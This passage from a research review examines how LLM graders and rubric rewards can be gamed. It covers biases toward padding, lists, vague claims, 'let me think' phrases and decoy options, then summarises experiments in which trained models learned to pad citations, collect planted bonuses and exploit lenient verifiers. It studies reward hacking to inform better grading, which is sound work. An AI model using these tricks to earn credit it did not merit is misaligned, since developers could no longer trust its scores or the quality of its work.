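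Stronger graders are generally less swayed by padding. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added the same generic padding to answers in LLMBar, a collection of answer pairs in which the worse answer often looks attractive. Their measure of verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to about 0.13 for several MiniMax models. These numbers are not comparable with Soumik's, which use a different scale. Even without padding, Qwen3-1.7B chose the better answer in only 46 percent of LLMBar pairs, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Fixed padding is also a mild test, because a model that learns to pad can fit its filler to the question.

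These graders are all older than the best models now available. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that the models penalize padding. Each of the 500 questions had two answers that reached the right result, one clearer than the other. The researchers padded the worse answer in one test and the better one in another. Because a grader's choice sometimes changes even when the prompt doesn't, they also sent every original pair twice and counted only the changes beyond that background rate. They called a grader biased if it reacted wrongly to clearly more than 5 in 100 prompts.

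When the better answer was padded, all five of the 2026 models met that standard, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, tested for comparison, rewarded padding. Many earlier studies had padded only the worse answer, where a grader that penalizes padding looks perfectly accurate. This may explain why the bias against padding attracted less attention than the bias toward it.

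This tendency may not be a bias. The two answers in each pair differed only in clarity and coherence, and padding makes an answer less clear, so a padded version of the better answer may have become the worse one. For alternatives criteria, it matters more whether graders can tell filler from useful length. If a strong grader simply penalizes length, it will mark down Answer B for its five hopeless options, but it may also mark down a version of Answer A that adds a careful paragraph on capacity. This mistake is likely, given how poorly graders judged necessity in the tests by Ryu and colleagues.

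### List formatting

An agent usually presents its alternatives as a list, and some graders are biased toward lists regardless of their content. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers with a particular kind of formatting, removed it, and had graders compare the two versions. An unbiased grader would choose the formatted version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it 75.75 percent of the time for lists and 89.5 percent for bold type, with ties counted as half. For lists, six open models ranged from 50 to 93.5 percent.

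ArmoRM was one of the open models with almost no preference for lists, favoring them 50.5 percent of the time. It scores several qualities of an answer separately and then combines the scores. Rubrics also split a judgment into parts, so they may reduce the bias toward lists too. But ArmoRM preferred bold type 98 percent of the time, so separate scores did not prevent every formatting bias.

A grader can learn to favor lists from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model, a grader that outputs a single number, on preference data from which they had removed every example with a list. It scored the list version higher 51 percent of the time. When they added examples in which the list version always won, equal to 0.7 percent of the original data, the figure rose to 77.5 percent.

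Soumik's results show that a grader can favor lists without favoring length. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to favor shorter answers, but it strongly favored answers in markdown (simple code for headings, bullets and bold type) over the same content in plain prose (+0.68). Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose the markdown version 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it in 73 to 97 percent of the same pairs.

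*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison of graders with human judges, found a milder problem with lists. It studied five features of answers: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers made 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged every pair. The paper reports "skew", which is how often a grader prefers the version with more of the feature, and "miscalibration", which is how often the grader disagrees with the majority of the three people.

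The distinction matters because a grader can have a strong preference that people share. The reward models were highly skewed towards lists, but their miscalibration on lists was only about 15 percent, the lowest of the five features, because people liked lists too. In the models' training data, when only one of the two answers had a list, people chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time.

People may also be impressed by a tidy layout, so low miscalibration doesn't prove that lists deserve a higher score. If people share the grader's bias, checking the grader against human ratings would not expose it. When one agent weighs two alternatives in a paragraph and another puts the same reasoning in bullet points, the second may score higher for no good reason. That does little harm in itself, but training that favours bullet points also favours the format in which a superficial option is easiest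 to write. A bullet point can be three words long, whereas a paragraph that names an option usually has to say something about it.

### Many vague claims against a few specific ones

Of the five features Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, vagueness is the most relevant to superficial options. They define vagueness bias as a preference for many unspecific claims over a few specific ones. For example, a vague answer to a question about the benefits of exercise is that it helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being. A specific answer is that exercise reduces fat around the organs, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, with an explanation of how. These answers differ in much the same way as Answer B, which lists eight one-line options, and Answer A, which gives reasons about two.

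Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs and equally often on the jargon pairs, which is worse than chance. The researchers also tested three general-purpose models as graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Of the five features, these models differed most from human judgment on length and vagueness. Most of the vagueness questions were about research on language processing, and all three models have since been superseded, so the result may not hold for a current grader reading a repair plan. Still, it is the best available reason to expect some graders to overrate a broad, thin list of alternatives.

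Strong graders seem better at ignoring specifics that add nothing. Zhou and colleagues had a model add needless figures and technical terms to the worse answer in a pair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 lost less than 2 percent of their correct verdicts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 46 percent. A hopeless option with invented numbers, such as "replace all 412 servers", would probably fool only a weak grader.

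### Phrases that imitate deliberation

An agent can also claim to have thought hard, and Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* that graders can respond to the mere appearance of thinking. They first noticed that reasoning models tended to favour whichever answer came last. On one set of preference data, DeepSeek-R1 picked the better answer 60 percent of the time when that answer came first and 85 percent when it came second. The researchers suspected that the model treated the earlier text as reasoning and the later text as a conclusion, because its training examples have that order.

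Researchers inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers being judged. This pushed verdicts towards the later answer, an effect they called "superficial reflection bias". DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, behaved similarly, and the researchers suggest that it shared some training data with DeepSeek-R1.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on 500 pairs with 11 graders, always placing the better answer first so that the phrase would pull the grader towards the worse one. The phrase overturned between 7 percent (Qwen3-8B) and 34 percent (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) of correct verdicts. Three strong reasoning models were no more vulnerable than the other graders, with 9 percent of correct verdicts overturned for o4-mini, 11 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

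Some of those changes were probably due to chance, since Zhou and colleagues did not subtract the changes that occur when a grader sees the same pair again. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, the 2026 models changed about 2 to 9 percent of their verdicts when they repeated their judgments of answers to ordinary user questions. Across all twelve of Zhou and colleagues' bias tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so the net loss of accuracy was small.

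This design also differs from an agent's report. The phrase stood between two answers and was part of neither, which made the second look like a correction of the first. An agent that pads its report would write something like "after carefully weighing every alternative" inside its own answer. A grader could count that sentence as evidence of thought, or it could detect that no weighing follows. Neither study tested this, but adding the sentence to Answer C would be an easy way to do so.

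### How people respond to weak arguments

Experiments on people suggest when weak material helps and when it backfires. In *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave students either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam. They also varied the students' stake in the issue by telling some that the exam might be introduced soon enough to affect them and others that it was years away.

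Students with nothing at stake agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. They apparently took the number of arguments as a sign that the case was good. Students who might have to sit the exam paid attention to the content. Nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three did, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three did.

Petty and Cacioppo attribute the difference to how much thought the reader gives the message. On this account, a tired engineer approving the twentieth repair plan of the day would be more impressed by Answer B than an engineer whose own service is failing. The AI graders of 2023 behaved rather like the students with nothing at stake, while the 2026 models behave more like the attentive students, at least when given plain filler. This is only an analogy, because a model has no personal stake in what it grades.

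A weak addition may lower people's opinion of otherwise strong material. In one experiment in *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012), people would pay an average of $242 for an iPod with a cover, but only $177 when a free song download was added. But people who had to put together an offer for someone else tended to include the song. The researchers conclude that presenters think each favourable item adds to the total, while evaluators form something closer to an average.

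An evaluator of this kind resembles the rule that scores an answer by its mean mark, so one shallow option would lower Answer A's score. The experiment also shows that people pad even when padding hurts them. The presenters could not learn from the buyers' reactions, whereas a model in training receives a score for every answer it writes. Training should therefore remove padding if the grader averages the options' marks and reinforce it if the grader counts options. The model's initial beliefs about graders should matter less than a presenter's beliefs about buyers.

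### Dominated options as decoys

Some weak options can make another option look better rather than make the list look broader. Suppose someone is choosing between A and B, which have different strengths. A third option, C, is worse than A in every respect but better than B in one. Hardly anyone chooses C, yet adding it makes more people choose A. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, or decoy effect. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) takes the standard design from a 1982 study by Huber and colleagues. That design compares the choices of people who see only A and B with those of people who see all three.

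In the payments failure, A could be undoing the release and B switching off the new feature. Undoing the release is more certain to remove the faulty code, but switching off the feature is faster. C could be reinstalling last week's version. C is no faster or more certain than undoing the release and throws away more good changes, so undoing the release dominates it. But C is more certain to remove the fault than switching off the feature, so that option doesn't dominate it. Next to C, undoing the release may look like a moderate choice that an engineer could approve without much thought. Spetzler and colleagues exclude this kind of decoy from a good set of alternatives.

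Language models show the attraction effect in some settings. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between two job candidates with different strengths. The models were more likely to choose one of them when the options also included a decoy, a third candidate who was worse than that one in every respect. The effect was strongest when the decoy was strictly worse on numerical qualifications, but in a first experiment GPT-4 showed no sign of it when choosing a mechanical engineer. The researchers also found weaker evidence of an effect from "phantom" decoys, which are attractive but unavailable options. These matter here because an agent can list infeasible options too.

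*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) reports a similar shift in a traffic simulation, where a language model reviews each day's travel and indicates which routes to use more often. When Sun and Li added an inferior toll road, traffic moved towards the original toll road.

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) found the opposite pattern in a different kind of model. They tested Jev, which returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. Jev sorted short texts, mostly customer requests, into categories. Every type of added option shifted the odds between the right category and its strongest wrong rival. Those odds would not have changed if they depended only on the two categories.

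But when the added category resembled the wrong rival, it lowered the rival's probability and improved the odds of the right answer by about 10 percent. An attraction effect would have raised the rival's probability. The difference may come from the task, because one category label cannot be better than another on several qualities, as one job candidate can. Accuracy did fall from 85 to 81 percent with a list of 255 options, most of them unrelated to the text.

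The models in these tests chose an option themselves, whereas a grader reads an agent's recommendation along with the alternatives the agent says it rejected. The two tasks are similar enough that a decoy could plausibly make the recommendation look better to a grader, but nobody has measured whether it would. Most of the hopeless options in Answers B and C, such as closing the shop until Monday, wouldn't work as decoys because they are worse than every serious option on the list and so don't favour any one of them. A list of random hopeless options would seldom contain a decoy that favours the agent's recommendation.

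### From a grader's bias to a model's habit

A test like this shows that a particular edit would raise a score, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen that edit if the model already makes it occasionally. Language models often write long lists, so training can easily reinforce them. They would produce a decoy with the right combination of faults much less often, so training might never reinforce one, even if the grader were easy to fool.

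In other respects, the tests may underestimate how well a model could game a grader. Researchers usually try one or a few edits on each answer and report the average effect, whereas training produces many variations and keeps the ones that score well. Edits can differ widely in their effects, which an average doesn't show. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers in an emotional tone, the particular pair of answers and its rewrite accounted for 90 percent of the variation in whether the language models changed their verdicts. Some rewrites changed almost every grader's verdict, and others changed almost none. Even if typical filler doesn't affect a grader's scores, some particular kind may, and a model that samples thousands of answers has a good chance of finding it.

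Counting changed verdicts also misses smaller effects. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight decision models like Jev alongside the language models. Under four kinds of irrelevant cue, including emotional tone and a claim that most people prefer one answer, a typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict on 19 to 24 percent of prompts. Such a shift doesn't matter if only the verdict is used, but it does when the probability serves as a reward, because training responds to small differences too.

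Current graders mark down padding, which would discourage a model from writing obvious filler but could also encourage filler that is harder to recognise. For example, a model could describe a serious alternative in a weakened form that is easy to reject, and the description would still be specific, relevant and short. None of these experiments tested an edit like that.

The grader's instructions also differ. A grader asked which of two answers is better can mark down a padded one, but a grader asked only whether an answer "considers at least three alternatives" cannot do so if the answer names three. Naming an item without analysing it can be enough to raise a rubric reward. A model such as GPT-6.1 Sol might therefore rank Answer C lower in a direct comparison and still give it full marks on that criterion.

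## Training experiments in which models learned to pad their answers

A weakness in a grader harms training only if the model learns to exploit it. No published experiment has tested this with an alternatives criterion, so the closest evidence comes from four 2026 studies. They rewarded models for citing reasons, covering facts, writing in a favoured style or appearing to have solved a problem, then checked whether the answers had actually improved.

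The four studies share some limits. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most were near the lower end, which is small by current standards. They answered questions about access rules, medicine, science and mathematics or followed writing instructions, and none acted as an agent. In two studies, other language models judged whether the answers had improved, so errors that those judges shared with the training grader could go unnoticed. The other two studies could check answers with a program.

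### Citing every possible reason

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles training on lists of alternatives. The experiment used access rules, which are programs that allow or block requests such as sending an email. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the login, the destination and whether the message contains passwords. The model reads the request, the rules and the decision, then explains the decision in two to four sentences.

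Because a program makes the decision, the researchers could find out which features mattered by trying all 124,416 possible requests. They looked for "minimal sufficient reasons", which are sets of features that settle the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer do so if any one of them is removed. For example, if the rules block anyone without a login from sending passwords, the lack of a login and the presence of passwords settle the decision together, and the user's role and the destination are irrelevant.

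The exact reward is the F1 score of the cited features, minus penalties for excessive length and for misstating the decision. Features that belong to a true reason are like serious alternatives, and irrelevant features are like superficial ones.

The researchers then trained the model on cruder rewards and used the exact one only as a check. Two of these cruder rewards do not penalize irrelevant features. The sufficiency reward measures how close the cited features come to determining the decision. Citing all ten features always gets the maximum score, because no other feature is left to change the decision. The recall-only reward gives credit for covering a true reason and ignores any other features cited.

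After first learning the task from examples, Qwen3-4B had an exact score of 0.731. After 150 steps of training on the sufficiency reward, that reward was 0.940, but the exact score had fallen to 0.667. Under the recall-only reward, the reported score reached 0.974 and the exact score fell to 0.692. Training on the exact reward raised the exact score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

| Reward used in training | Exact score at the end | Features cited, start to end | Words, start to end |
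|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, first run | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 | 65 to 54 |
| Exact, second run | 0.905 | 4.0 to 3.8 | 67 to 50 |
| Sufficiency, first run | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 | 65 to 57 |
| Sufficiency, second run | 0.639 | 5.1 to 8.6 | 68 to 58 |
| Recall-only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 | 70 to 60 |

The padded answers cited more features but became shorter. In one answer from the end of training, the model explained why the rules had blocked an email. It mentioned that the sender was an intern with no login and a record of violations, and that the message contained personal data and passwords and was going to a public address. Only three of the eight features it cited mattered. The answer scored 1.00 on the sufficiency reward and 0.55 on the exact reward. It reads like a careful explanation, and a developer who monitored only length would not have noticed the padding. A model could similarly add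 three-word options to a list of alternatives without making its whole answer longer.

The training runs also included a reward that checked only whether the answer stated the right decision. Nearly every answer did, so all the answers in a group got the same score, and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Training on an "at least three" criterion should stall in the same way.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second small model, Phi-3.5-mini. In all ten repeat runs, training on the sufficiency reward led to a lower exact score than training on the exact reward, and in seven the difference was more than twice its standard error. But the drop was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs, and several attempts to explain this discrepancy failed. Such a reward therefore seems to cause padding reliably, but the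 experiment is a poor guide to how much damage the padding does. In repeat runs with the same settings, the drop was 0.12 for the recall-only reward and 0.08 for the sufficiency reward.

A language model can do part of this grading safely. In one run, a small Claude model identified the features each answer cited, and a program then calculated precision and recall as before. The exact score reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. The scoring rule still penalized irrelevant features, and the grader only had to report what the answer contained.

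F1 can also hide padding that a model has already learned. The researchers tested six versions of the model on five sets of real access rules from public software. The version trained on the sufficiency reward cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and a precision of 0.702. It had the highest average F1 of the six, 0.779, although the differences were within the margin of error. It probably scored well because these rule sets have only three to ten features, many of them relevant, so citing everything lowers precision only slightly. F1 would have the same weakness on decisions where most of the conceivable options are serious.

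An alternatives criterion gives a model more freedom than this task did, because the model here could cite only ten features, whereas an agent can invent any number of options. But a filler option such as "rewrite the payments service tonight" is easier to recognise than a true but irrelevant fact about an intern. The rewards also depended only on which features an answer cited, regardless of what it said about them, so the experiment tests how a model names options without testing how it weighs them.

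### Credit that better graders refuse

In most rubrics, each criterion needs a judgment that no program can make. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the grader gets those judgments wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. The model learned from the scores of a training grader, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference grader, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, only checked the results.

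The main measure is the exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three members of the panel rejected:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_j w_j N_{j,t} J_{j,t}}{\sum_j w_j N_{j,t}}.$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, $N_{j,t}$ is 1 if the credit is new at check $t$, and $J_{j,t}$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If an answer earns 10 new points and the panel rejects 4 of them, the rate is 40 percent. Since one panel member can block a rejection, the measure probably understates the problem.

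With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. By the end, most of the new credit was for criteria that the panel thought the answers did not meet. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the rate did not rise and stayed between 15 and 28 percent. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with the weaker grader on the medical questions, started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points. The problem therefore did not shrink with model size over that range.

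The starting level may be partly chance, because an inconsistent grader will sometimes credit a criterion it marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. The rise is better evidence that the model was learning to exploit the grader. Results from an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support this reading. The model trained with the weaker grader improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept its gain.

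Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by type of mistake. The last column below gives invented examples of what each mistake could look like in the payments failure.

| Mistake by the grader | Share of cases | Possible example with alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a criterion that has several | 32.9% | Credits "names and weighs alternatives" when the answer only names them |
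| Checks the topic and not the claim | 21.1% | Credits a remark that other fixes are possible |
| Infers something the answer never states | 17.9% | Assumes the agent considered adding capacity because it mentions traffic |
| Accepts a claim without the required reason | 16.6% | Credits "the backup provider is unsuitable" with no explanation |
| Accepts a related idea as the same one | about 8% | Counts restarting the servers as adding capacity |
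| Accepts an incomplete list | about 3% | Credits two alternatives when the criterion requires three |

The last type, which the researchers call incomplete enumeration, seems the closest to padding but is the rarest. It also covers cases in which a criterion requires an explanation of every item and the grader accepts a list without explanations. It may be rare partly because few criteria require such explanations. If a criterion requires only three options, a grader that credits three hopeless ones has made no mistake, so such cases would not appear in the table.

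The more common mistakes are a greater concern. The most frequent was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion, and "Weighs alternatives before recommending an action" has two parts, since it requires both alternatives and weighing. Another mistake, which the researchers call topical alignment, was checking the topic and not the claim. This would reward a sentence that merely mentions other options. The weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both. A better grader should therefore credit fewer unweighed options, but it could still credit some.

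A model that can see its rubric doesn't need training to satisfy it. When the researchers put the criteria in the untrained model's prompt, its score from the panel on medical questions rose from 0.25 to 0.75. That is about twice the best score that training achieved without showing the model the rubric. An agent that knows it will get credit for considering alternatives can likewise start listing them without training.

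### A strong grader and a worse answer

The stronger training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made fewer mistakes, but the answers still got worse when judged without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare medical answers from the model trained with this grader against those from the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. Without it, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. The panel also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

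| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics put 90.2 percent of their weight on presence criteria, which require a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style. During training, the share of these criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent. For absence criteria, such as a ban on invented claims, the share fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The model's answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

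Some of these criteria, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", closely resemble an alternatives criterion. Criteria that ask for such lists make up 17.9 percent of the weight, and the share that the model met rose from 28.0 to 46.1 percent. The share rose less for criteria that require a specific statement, from 21.1 to 33.7 percent. It rose most for criteria that ask for disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, probably because a model can add the same advice to see a doctor to almost any answer. A stock option such as "do nothing and monitor the situation" would be just as easy to add to almost any decision.

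The comparison without the rubric somewhat favored shorter answers. Under its instructions, judges had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none, and also rate conciseness. The score for factual correctness depended on the number of errors, so an answer with twice as many claims would lose marks even if each claim was as reliable as before. Something close to this may have happened during training. As answers to the same question met more of the presence criteria, they contained more claims and more errors, but the share of claims that were wrong barely changed. The lower ratings are still reasonable, because the number of wrong statements matters to a patient or an engineer as well as the share. But judges with other instructions might have found a smaller decline.

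On the HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. Absence criteria hold 22.5 percent of the weight in that rubric, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this better balance helps to explain the difference. The balance could explain why judges with and without the rubric agreed more often, but not why ratings given without a rubric fell less, because the model never trained on HealthBench. A simpler explanation for the smaller fall is that the model's answers to those questions grew less, from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters.

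The researchers see missing penalties as a likely cause of the decline, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes it to adding up points, which favors the criteria that are easiest to meet. Under either explanation, a more accurate grader would not be enough to stop padding. The medical result does not show that this holds for alternatives, because listing three correct symptoms helps a patient, unlike listing three repairs that have no chance of working. The researchers also trained only one model in each configuration, so they could not measure how much the result varies between runs.

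### How soon a model finds a planted weakness

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model has learned to exploit or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. In their test environment, called CHERRL, one grader scores the answer against a rubric and a second checks only whether the answer has a chosen feature. The reward is

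$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b,$$

where $R_{\text{clean}}$ is the first grader's score, $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and $\alpha$ is the bonus, usually 0.5. The features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself and a rigid three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of them on two tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering medical questions (HealthBench).

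They dated the start of hacking to the step when the reward had risen clearly above the clean score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. Since any exact threshold would be arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. By this measure, the model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

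| Task and favoured feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, warm closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good answers and in poor ones before hacking began. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both, and a lower ratio means it was more common in poor answers. There were only six runs, but on both tasks hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. The researchers suggest that training on good answers also strengthens whatever features tend to come with them, so the model soon produces those features often enough to encounter the bonus.

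Naming several options may be a feature of this kind. People who think carefully about a decision usually mention alternatives, as do models trained on their writing. Such lists are therefore probably more common in good answers than in poor ones. If so, a model would start earning credit for listing options early in training. This is an inference, because nobody has measured the odds ratio for lists of alternatives.

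The three-part format looks like the best analogue for such a list, but the model was slow to learn it. For most features, the share of answers that had the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after hacking began. For the format, that share took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, and on the medical questions the model never learned to exploit it. This is probably because the format was difficult. When simply asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66 percent of the time with the format and at least 95 percent of the time with the others. The check for the format also ignored ordinary numbered and bulleted lists, which often occur naturally. A list of one-line options is much easier to write, so a model would probably learn it about as quickly as this one learned a favoured word.

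Hacking also began sooner when the bonus was larger. On the medical questions with particular words, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. An alternatives criterion worth three points out of thirty adds only 0.1 to the score, less than the smallest bonus tested, so hacking might take longer to appear.

Every model that learned to collect the bonus did worse on the test that matched its training than a model trained on the clean score alone. Those trained to follow instructions scored between 23.7 and 27.3, below the untrained model's 31.7. A short closing phrase does little damage to an answer, so much of the loss probably came from training that went into collecting the bonus instead of the task. Learning to pad answers with alternatives could also make a model worse at its task, which would be harder for a reader to see than the clutter.

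An AI auditor that could look back and forth through the training records found all six cases and dated the start of each to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that checked each sampled step separately missed three. An answer with six options looks normal by itself, so a developer would be more likely to notice padding by comparing it with the model's answers to similar questions earlier in training.

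### Which weakness comes first

A grader usually has several weaknesses, and a model in training does not exploit them all. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which weakness a model would exploit first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a language model comparing each answer to the correct one. Some graders of this kind accept absurd answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, marked a single opening brace as correct on 69 percent of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 86 percent.

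Since a model can learn only tricks that it already produces sometimes, the researchers multiplied that rate by how often the grader accepts the trick. They call the expected number of rewards per training step the exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step (256 in these runs), $p$ is the share of answers in which the untrained model uses the trick and $a$ is the share of those that the grader wrongly accepts. In one run, the model claimed in 2.13 percent of its answers to have checked the result with advanced algorithms, and the grader accepted this 61 percent of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. A vague appeal to theorems succeeded 90 percent of the time, but the model used it in only 0.59 percent of answers, for an exposure of 1.4. It learned to exploit the claim about algorithms first.

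The model learned to exploit a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven graders. In all 12, the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That trick was the one the grader accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the model used most often in only 2. For six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of tricks for which exposure and one of these simpler measures gave different predictions, and they recorded the predictions before training. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

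General accuracy was a poor guide to which grader the model would exploit. On hard problems, the model exploited one grader in all three runs, even though that grader was 97.9 percent accurate on ordinary answers. It exploited a related grader with 93.3 percent accuracy in only one run. The more accurate grader was also more likely to accept the tricks the model used. Accuracy may have been a poor guide in the medical study too, where the model exploited GPT-4o-mini far more than GPT-OSS-120B, although GPT-4o-mini scored only about 4 points lower out of 100 on a set of verdicts by medical experts.

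In the mathematics experiments, the original model used one of the 14 tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers added examples of the tricks to the data on which they first fine-tuned it. Models don't need added examples to produce lists of options. If 30 percent of a model's answers contained a shallow list and the grader wrongly credited a fifth of those, the exposure would be about 15 with 256 answers per step. In the main runs, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. The comparison is rough, because an accepted trick in mathematics earns the whole reward, while an accepted list earns only a few points of a rubric.

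Models learned tricks on hard problems, in 12 of 21 runs, but never on easy ones. On a hard problem, a successful trick may be the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, most answers are already right, and a trick earns no more than they do. But credit for listing alternatives is added to the credit for a good decision, so an agent can gain by padding in both cases. On hard decisions, it has few other ways to earn points, and on easy ones, every answer has the right diagnosis and only the listed alternatives differ.

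Exposure depends on the model, the grader and other training settings. *SimHack* (2026) reports that a model that hacks more often before training can take longer to start hacking habitually, and that the same starting model can develop the habit at very different times under different settings. Lyu and colleagues kept nearly all of these settings fixed, so their threshold of 1.92 is unlikely to hold under different ones.

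A developer could still estimate exposure to this kind of gaming before training on an alternatives criterion. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 sample answers for each starting model and set of problems. For an alternatives criterion, somebody would have to mark the superficial options in such a sample and count how many the grader credited.

One estimate would not be enough, because a second trick can replace the first. In three of the four runs that paired a common trick with one that the grader accepted more often, the model exploited the common trick first and switched to the other by the end of training. Once nearly every answer uses the same trick, that trick earns no more than the average, so only one with a higher success rate can still become more common. An agent might begin with one-line options because it already writes them often, then move to straw versions of real alternatives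 because a grader accepts those more readily. An estimate made before training would give little warning of this second stage if the agent rarely wrote straw versions then.

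## What happened when people were scored on, or required to list, alternatives

Medical examiners and US government departments have decades of experience with rules that reward thoroughness or require a comparison of options. Exam candidates and officials knew these rules, had good reason to satisfy them, and could often do so without making better decisions. Nobody seems to have counted superficial options in either setting, so the evidence is about related faults, such as credit for thoroughness, lists that omit a serious rival, and favourites chosen before the comparison began.

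### Examinations that rewarded thoroughness

In the 1960s, medical educators began to test clinical reasoning with "patient management problems", which simulated a case on paper. The candidate read a patient's complaint and worked towards a solution, earning a score for each action. According to *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning*, experts who worked through the same case disagreed about the best path and about how much credit each decision deserved. A candidate's scores on different cases correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2.

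Farmer and Page (2005), in *A practical guide to assessing clinical decision-making skills*, add that the scoring often rewarded thorough data gathering over good decisions. Experienced doctors didn't outscore junior ones, though examiners had expected them to. Noise may partly explain this, since one case could take 90 minutes and it is hard to distinguish any two groups with so few cases. But scoring that rewards every sensible question also gives experts no credit for knowing which questions to skip.

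Checklists raised the same problem in practical examinations. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through a series of stations, often with actors as patients, while an examiner ticks off what they do. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) reported that experienced doctors scored no better than trainees on checklists, although examiners' overall ratings favoured the experienced doctors. A likely reason is that experienced doctors can recognise a condition after a few questions, and they lose marks for the checklist questions they then don't ask.

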